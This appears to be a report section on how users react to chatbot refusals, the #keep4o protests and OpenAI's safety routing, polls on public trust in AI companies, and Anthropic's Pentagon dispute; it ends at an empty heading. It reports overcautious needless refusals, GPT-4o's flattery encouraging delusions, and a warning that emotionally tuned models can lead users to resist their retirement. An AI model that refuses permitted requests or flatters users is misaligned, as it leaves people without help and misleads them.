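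Whether a measure came from the legal department matters less than whether it benefits the company even when it fails to protect users. A clause in the terms of use may help in court whether or not it has ever changed anyone's behaviour. A system that estimates ages may help there too, because the company can cite it as proof of reasonable care, but it reduces the number of injured teenagers only if it identifies them correctly and ChatGPT then treats them differently. The evidence that ChatGPT for Teens protects its users is mixed at best. Fortune reports that in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said some of the product's protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe product for teenagers.

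## How do users react to refusals and safety restrictions?

Users usually dislike a refusal, but they mind it less when the chatbot gives a reason or answers part of the question. Few researchers have asked users why they think the restrictions exist, so we know much less about that. Most people never read a safety framework or a system card, so these restrictions are often the only safety commitments they encounter.

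A user can run into a guardrail in several forms:

- A flat refusal turns down the request and says nothing more.
- A partial answer covers the subject in general terms but leaves out details that someone could misuse.
- A warning comes attached to an answer, such as advice to check a dose with a doctor.
- A referral sends the user to someone else, such as a crisis helpline.
- A silent switch passes the user's message to a more cautious model without asking.

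### How the form of a refusal changes the reaction

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested four styles of refusal. One study covered requests the chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests its maker's policies ruled out. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else.

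Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment that also varied the user's intentions. They gave 480 Americans eight questions each to put to a chatbot, with a harmless motive for half of them and a harmful one for the rest. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book or as someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot's replies were written in advance, and participants rated each one from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the researchers' regression results.

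| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Participants playing someone with bad intentions also preferred a full answer, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a guardrail works. The questions seemed harmless, such as how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, so the experiment is better evidence about needless refusals than about refusals to help build a weapon.

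Partial answers did much better than the other alternatives to a full answer. Zheng and colleagues defined them as deliberately vague replies that never mention leaving anything out, so a user could mistake one for a full answer. A company could avoid this by saying what it had withheld, but the experiment didn't test whether people would like that version as much.

People seem to resent being refused on moral grounds more than being told that the chatbot can't do something. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Voters, who could also declare a tie, preferred ordinary answers in 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons in 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds in 8%. Ethical refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive,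 such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. The two kinds of refusal were responses to different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

Explaining refusals has limits too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans the answers to 18 questions. Some answers were correct and others were deliberately false, and most groups also saw either two or four refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a five-point scale. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

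Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They also rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did. This is discouraging for a company that hopes refusals will make it look careful. But the chatbot refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons, and participants had nothing to lose by believing a false answer.

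### Why users think the restrictions exist

These experiments measured how people felt about a refusal, not what they thought the company's reasons were. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of refusals in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals. The interviews can show which explanations people give, but six users are far too few to show how common each one is.

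One user called flat refusals "corporate" and thought they showed carelessness toward users. Another told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt the chatbot was no longer on his side and began to wonder what the company would do with the information. He also thought companies designed the safeguards with abusers in mind, although most people were only trying to get help.

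Some users saw cultural bias in refusals. A woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide asked about ritual uses of a prayer, and ChatGPT answered that it couldn't break curses for her. She blamed "Western normative frameworks". Refusals can also look political when a model won't help someone get around a bad rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying refusals, cites research suggesting that models may refuse to help people evade rules whether those rules are just, unjust or absurd.

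Some users saw care in a refusal, though sometimes only later. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but came to think that it "did the right thing". A disabled woman in the same study was wary of the helpline that chatbots recommend, because calling it can lead to a police visit.

The wording of refusals may encourage people to take them personally. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed how chatbots turn down unsafe requests and found that they first apologise but then tend to raise the stakes. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said she felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. She preferred a companion app that said it was still learning how to discuss the topic. That wording is kinder, but misleading if the company has decided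 that the app shouldn't discuss the topic.

Critics online often say that AI companies refuse requests to avoid fines and bad publicity. The claim has some basis, since OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Nobody seems to have measured how many users agree with these critics, but an inexpensive survey could do so by showing people a refusal and asking whom they think it protects.

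### The protests over GPT-4o

The largest public protest against a chatbot's restrictions began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024, and many users liked its warm style. People objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

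In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example in creative work. Many protesters also objected to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of OpenAI's models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's findings only partly support that, because a writer who has spent months learning to work with one model loses something practical when it disappears.

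Safety became central to the dispute in September. On 2 September, a week after the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The Decoder reports that OpenAI first described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Later that month, users noticed ChatGPT switching models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category. In his statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

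Paying customers complained that they weren't getting the model they had selected. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Users couldn't turn the switching off. On OpenAI's forum, a user wrote in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that the switching was disrupting ongoing projects. The user suspected a bug even after customer support had explained that the switching was a safety test.

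The accusation of secrecy was partly fair. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, lex-au acknowledges that OpenAI had announced a routing system weeks earlier, but says it switched people to an undocumented model without their consent. OpenAI had told users about a narrower system than the one they got, and didn't tell them when it was operating.

OpenAI kept the routing but made it more visible. By October, it was telling users they would sometimes see a "Used GPT-5" note under a reply, according to a passage quoted in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another thread on its forum. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system, and that many users and experts welcomed the new safeguards while others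 accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. In mid-October, Altman conceded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful to many people without them. He promised to relax the restrictions in most cases.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the decision on 29 January. The first protest had won users about six more months with the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted to keep or regain access to GPT-4o, and 21% opposed changes to its behaviour, such as rerouting and safety mechanisms.

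These percentages are rough because Wu had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts and hadn't finished checking the results. Wu also didn't record what users thought OpenAI's motives were. Some suspected commercial motives, including a poster in Lai's sample who urged others not to hate GPT-5 because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy". It didn't help that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and wrote "I hope it dies soon".

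### Too strict and too lax at the same time

Bereaved families wanted OpenAI to act faster against GPT-4o, the model the protesters were defending. Matthew Raine called on OpenAI in his September 2025 Senate testimony to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or take GPT-4o off the market. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI had known GPT-4o was dangerous from the day it launched, and accused Altman of hiding behind its public relations team. In November, seven more lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. Common Sense Media's later criticism of ChatGPT for Teens shows that groups representing parents still found the protections too weak a year later.

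Part of the disagreement is about GPT-4o itself. Its supporters valued it for being warm and accepting, but a model that readily accepts what people say can also encourage delusions. OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. Protesters could reasonably find this argument unfair, because it turns their objections into evidence against them.

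Even a good detection system would give some families reason to complain that it failed someone, and nearly everyone it interrupts reason to complain that they didn't need it. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share OpenAI estimated in October 2025. A system that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will miss 150 people in danger and interrupt 19,970 who are not. If OpenAI makes the system more sensitive, so that it recognises 97% and wrongly flags 5%, it will miss only 45 people in danger but interrupt 49,925 who are not.

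A better system could reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, so the trade-off between them doesn't excuse every failure. A company can also make false alarms less annoying. The professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed thought guardrails could be too crude as well as too weak. They generally supported referring people to human help, but said a clinician would first ask questions to find out how serious the danger was. One warned that a person who already felt hopeless could take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

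Both sides also suspected OpenAI of putting itself first. The rerouting annoyed paying customers, so it doesn't look like an attempt to please them. But like the parental controls, it came soon after a lawsuit over a death, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was protecting its users or itself.

### The users who don't complain

Most people who run into a guardrail never post about it. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's far larger collection came from 6,270. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, so the protesters were a small share even of GPT-4o's remaining users. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem because they took many of the refusals they showed people from news stories and Reddit discussions, where bad experiences are more common.

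Chat logs include users who leave without commenting. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from 15 older models to estimate how often a refusal ends a conversation. A model can refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, partly by chance. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of their requests.

There was enough data for 13 precise estimates, some for the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users may have become more likely to continue, apparently because persistent users kept retrying the refused request.

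Refusals can therefore lead some users to disengage, but the effect varies a lot with the model and its users. The logs don't show whether people who left also cancelled a subscription. They also come from public research collections, not from the paying customers who protested about GPT-4o.

Most of this research records people's first reactions, which may be harsher than their later ones. In Tang and colleagues' survey, users and professionals rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.5 out of 7, or slightly harmful, and the long-term effects at 4.1, or about neutral. They were mostly judging other people's experiences, so the difference is weak evidence that anyone's opinion changed. Researchers would learn more by following up with people months after a refusal, including those who had been in danger at the time.

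## Does the public believe AI companies about safety?

Most Americans don't trust AI companies to act responsibly, but most think the dangers those companies warn about could be real, and a very large majority want someone independent to set standards for the companies. Polls often combine these opinions into a single figure for "trust in AI", even though someone can believe that a company is careless, that its chief executive is honest about the risks, and that the government would do no better. Polls also include the many people who never post online about a refusal or a retired model.

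### Do people trust the companies to act responsibly?

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", the same share as in August 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Between those two surveys, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against biological weapons, Google DeepMind extended its safety framework, and OpenAI introduced parental controls, but confidence didn't rise. The measures may have raised confidence while the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, which came in the same period, lowered it.

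An annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup asks whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% said they did "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but a little higher than in 2023 and 2024. "Businesses" includes shops that use chatbots as well as the companies that build them, so the figure is only weak evidence of how much people trust AI developers.

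In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov put Anthropic's questions to 51,993 people aged 16 and over for a survey called the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed in the survey.

Anthropic paid for this survey, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. It did have an interest in the findings about regulation, since it published them with a reminder that it had proposed mandatory independent testing. The 15% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% distrust AI companies, because the total includes people who answered "don't know". Someone could also think a company is fairly careful and still not want it making decisions for everyone else.

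An older survey came closest to asking whether safety is only public relations. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers that 1,099 American adults gave between May and July 2023. One question was whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to "put safety over profits". The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and published only the average (3.19) and the standard deviation (2.40), a measure of spread. The only split of answers that fits both numbers is about 49% no, 29% not sure and 22% yes. Nobody seems to have repeated the question since the events of 2026.

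In May 2026, a CBS News and YouGov poll asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so many people must have thought the companies had both selfish and public-spirited motives.

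Some of this distrust has little to do with AI, so even a perfect safety record might not remove it. Gallup (2026) found in June that only 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies. The figure was 17% for both big business and newspapers, and 9% for Congress.

### How wording and counting change the result

The share of Americans who "trust" AI companies depends partly on whether "some" confidence counts as trust. In the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), 2% had a great deal of confidence in companies, 6% had quite a bit, 25% had some, 38% had not too much and 21% had none. Another 6% weren't sure. A journalist could accurately report that a third have at least some confidence, or that only 8% have at least quite a bit.

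Gallup counts "some" as trust in its survey with Bentley, but leaves it out of its headline figure for confidence in institutions. The table applies the same categories to three polls. The second, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies.

| Poll and subject | Strong trust or confidence | Some | Little or none |
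|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026: US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 8% | 25% | 59% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: leaders of AI companies | 3% | 21% | 74% |
| Gallup, June 2026: large technology companies | 20% | 38% | 41% |

Distrust is 15 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the Pew poll. Part of the difference may be that Quinnipiac asked about leaders, which could bring particular billionaires to mind, whereas Pew asked about companies. Pew also let people say they weren't sure. The Quinnipiac poll came out after a summer of break-ins by AI agents and a month of warnings, so distrust may have grown. These two polls don't show how much each factor contributed.

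This makes it risky to combine figures from different pollsters into a trend. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys on AI in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* and warned that simple differences in terminology can produce very different answers. The safest evidence of change comes from one pollster repeating the same question. Pew's repeated question shows no change in confidence in companies since 2024, and Gallup's shows a small fall since 2025.

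### Do people believe the warnings?

In a Politico poll published in September 2026, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt. Landymore (2026), who reports the poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the sceptics are "a loud minority" and that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying".

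The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) adds that about half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings. That leaves roughly a quarter who gave neither answer. 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

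The pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with his warning five days before the poll began, and Amodei had published his call to slow down the day before. Respondents had probably seen more coverage of AI catastrophe that week than in most weeks.

Wording may largely explain why an earlier poll seems to show much less fear. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June thought human extinction from AI was likely. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might call the risk moderate but would not call it likely, so the 27% is better compared with the 37% in September who called the risk significant or almost certain. The gap is then 10 points, instead of 36 if moderate answers are counted, and the remaining differences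 in wording might explain some of that too.

Other polls also suggest that the public was already worried about AI before the September warnings. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the warnings, 64% said the same in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. None of these questions was about extinction, so opinion on that could still have changed.

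People can also believe a warning without giving it much thought. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. If company leaders wanted to frighten people into demanding action, they had had little success by June.

The public's fears also differ somewhat from the companies'. Amodei's essay was mostly about AI agents escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the Public Record, the most common worry was job loss (64%), followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

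### How someone can distrust a company and believe its warning

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans surveyed had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must have held both opinions, because the two shares add up to 147%.

People can believe AI is dangerous without trusting the companies that say so, because they have also heard about the danger from independent scientists, from news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems and from decades of films. Someone who learned about the risk from Geoffrey Hinton can agree with Altman about it and trust nothing else he says.

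A company's warning about its own product can also sound like an embarrassing admission, which people tend to believe even from a speaker they distrust. Critics such as Serazio would answer that AI companies' warnings are part of their sales pitch.

Distrust of AI companies can be a reason to fear AI. People who think the companies put profits first should expect them to be less careful, and so expect more harm from the technology. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 data, people who trusted the industry less saw more risk in AI. The correlation was moderate, at about -0.39 (-1 would mean that perceived risk always rose as trust fell). It doesn't show which opinion came first, and a general dislike of new technology could produce both.

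Believing that someone is sincere also doesn't mean trusting them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when companies predict vastly more powerful AI, the obvious response is to ask why they are racing to build it. When they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". Believing the leaders are sincere offers little reassurance, because it means concluding that they think AI might kill everyone and are building it anyway.

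The Politico figures are less informative about the 26% who called the warnings marketing. They may think the danger is invented, or that it's real and the companies are exploiting it. Since 37% of respondents didn't say the risk was moderate or higher, that group could include all of the 26% or very few of them. Breaking down the risk answers of those who suspected marketing would settle this. Such a question also captures mixed motives poorly, because a respondent who thinks the leaders are both sincere and advertising has to choose one answer or neither.

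### Whom do people want to check the companies?

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In July 2026, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about more specific measures. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

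Few people want the companies to write the rules themselves. In the same poll, 43% said that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. A smaller share, 26%, called the companies' warnings marketing. People seem more willing to believe the companies' warnings about the dangers of their products than to trust the rules they propose.

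Majorities of nearly 90% need some caution, though, because respondents can agree that companies should meet a standard without giving anything up. The Public Record instead made people choose the three measures that would do most to ensure AI benefits humanity. Holding companies legally liable for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%. "Independent watchdogs with real power" got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%. Almost everyone accepts independent oversight, but most people wouldn't put it among their top three measures.

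Public support for liability is a problem for companies that hope promises will be enough. Liability lets an injured person or the state take a company to court whether or not it promised to put safety before growth.

Americans are less clear about who should do the checking. The Public Record found that 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, far more than trusted AI companies. Only 20% trusted the federal government, and 20% trusted international bodies. Yet 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Pew found even less confidence in the government than in the companies, and 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. People may want the government to make companies cooperate, but someone independent of both to judge what the companies are doing.

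Americans disagree about who should monitor AI safety. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a survey of 1,000 adults by Just Capital, an organisation that studies how companies can win public trust, asked about this in August 2026. The most popular answer, a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, got only 23%. An industry coalition got 18%, an international board of experts 13%, and 20% weren't sure.

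The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire independent auditors. The public seems to want this, but the polls don't show whether people would consider an auditor independent if the company chose it, paid it and could cut passages from its reports. For these companies, that matters more than slightly higher support for independence in general.

Winning trust could also help companies politically. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI industry more were less likely to support slowing AI down, even after controlling for demographics and trust in government and in AI. Controlling for how risky people thought AI was removed about half of this link. The finding fits critics' suspicion that a reputation for safety can weaken demands for regulation, but it doesn't prove it, because people who already opposed regulation may have been more willing to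 trust companies.

### Do people who use AI trust the companies more?

The Public Record looked separately at the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. This group trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did, and was less inclined to slow or stop AI. Even so, 74% of them wanted the government involved in regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed.

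The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found something similar when it surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the 71% of non-users. Annenberg didn't ask about trust in companies. Its results also can't show that using AI makes people more optimistic, since optimists are more likely to start using it.

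Just Capital's survey appears to contradict Anthropic's finding about slowing down, because 78% of daily users supported a pause or slowdown, compared with 72% of all adults. This may be because Just Capital asked about slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, which keen users might see as a way to get better models. The survey was also small and didn't choose people at random, so the six-point gap could be chance. Daily users were also more likely than other people to say that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, by 72% to 55%.

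### Parties and age groups

Democrats and Republicans used to distrust AI companies about equally. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the companies. By February 2026, the figure had risen to 65% for Democrats and fallen to 53% for Republicans. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed even more. The share with little or none rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

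The most likely reason for the growing gap between the parties is the change of president in January 2025. People tend to have more confidence in a government run by their own party, and Trump's administration has been friendly to the AI industry. If that's right, the gap has little to do with what the companies said or did about safety.

Supporters of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump differed less about the danger of AI than about what to do. Among people who voted for Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, although Trump had played down such fears. 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause development.

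Young adults have lost trust fastest. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Pew found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, yet people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Familiarity with AI therefore doesn't always lead to trust, although heavy users are more optimistic overall. Young people may be thinking about their first job more than about safety frameworks. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026.

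### Other countries

Britons have been about as wary as Americans. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey from May 2023 in which 18% of British adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate it. Most of the figures in their review come from 2023, before the safety summits and the incidents of 2026.

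People in poorer countries are more willing to trust AI technology. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The question was about AI systems, though, and a person can trust a translation app without having an opinion of the company that made it.

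Trust in governments also varies a lot between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 37% trusted the United States to do so. The leading Western AI companies are all American, so people in other countries may have more reason to want checks that don't depend on the US government, though the survey didn't cover that.

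### Do people know what the companies have promised?

None of these polls shows whether people know of any particular safety commitment. Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, and 48% said a lot, but that could come from reading system cards or from seeing advertisements. No pollster asked whether respondents had heard that Anthropic once promised to pause training, or that it later withdrew the promise.

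The low trust figures therefore don't measure what people think of the commitments, since a person who has never heard of a safety framework can't have decided that it's public relations. Companies also can't cite the public's belief in their warnings as evidence that people believe their promises, because the polls asked about the danger and the leaders' sincerity, not the companies' commitments. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 73% of Americans thought businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Some of them may have read what companies publish and found it inadequate, but others may not have known it existed.

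To find out whether the public believes AI companies about safety, a pollster could first ask people to name any safety promise an AI company has made. The pollster could then describe a few real promises, mixed with invented ones to catch guessing, and ask which ones respondents had heard of and whether they thought the company had kept them.

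## Does a reputation for safety win trust or customers?

Anthropic won many new users in early 2026 by publicly refusing a demand from the US military, but there is little evidence that a general reputation for safety brings an AI company many customers. Companies and their critics tend to assume it does. Anthropic's leaders say that caring about safety helps them sell to businesses, and critics suspect they talk about safety in order to sell. Both could be wrong, because a reputation can't influence people who have no opinion of the company, and most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic.

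### How people rate individual companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies that Americans think of most readily. In 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Anthropic's emphasis on safety may not explain its higher rank, since Nvidia, which people know for its chips, came fourth, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). OpenAI had also come 68th in 2024, as Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) shows, so two years of new safety measures hadn't improved its rank.

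The poll doesn't measure safety directly. It scores companies on matters such as trust, character and the direction of the business, and Axios (2026) reports that the pollsters dropped values and good causes from the formula in 2026. Only people who say they know a company can rate it, and The Harris Poll (2026) lists a sample of 325 for each company. Anthropic first appeared in the poll in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so it has no earlier score for comparison.

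The polling firm Morning Consult also counts the people who don't know a company. In March and April 2026, it asked Americans whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results. In the table, "trust" means a lot or some, and "distrust" means not much or not at all. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out people with no opinion.

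| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among people with an opinion, Anthropic is trusted somewhat more than OpenAI but less than Google's and Microsoft's products. Among all Americans, its lead over OpenAI disappears, with trust exceeding distrust by 8 points for Anthropic and 9 for OpenAI.

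The people who know Anthropic probably aren't typical, either. In a YouGov (2026) survey of Americans who had recently used generative AI, 7.1% of knowledge workers, such as programmers and lawyers, liked Claude best, compared with 1.9% of frontline workers, such as drivers and cooks. Laughlin found that people with high incomes trust AI brands in general much more than people with low incomes do. Some of Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI may therefore come from who has heard of it rather than from anything it has done.

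Changes in trust don't closely follow the companies' safety records. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust (trust minus distrust) rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI and 5.5 for Elon Musk's xAI. The fall for xAI fits its failing grade in the AI Safety Index. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade, and trust in their brands moved in opposite directions.

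In May 2026, Morning Consult also showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, while 33% agreed that they dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns about risk. A company might benefit from a reputation for frankness in this climate, but only if people knew which company had it.

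### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly lost business by keeping to a limit it had set. It had never refused military work altogether. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) But Anthropic wanted two exceptions in its contracts, one for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

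The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in doing either of the things Anthropic was worried about, and another official said mass surveillance was already illegal (Zeale, 2026). On this account, the dispute was over whether a supplier may set terms for the military beyond what the law requires. Parnell gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree. The deals at stake were worth $200 million, according to Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026).

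Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might endanger national security. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The courts have disagreed about the designation. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

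### What happened to Claude and ChatGPT

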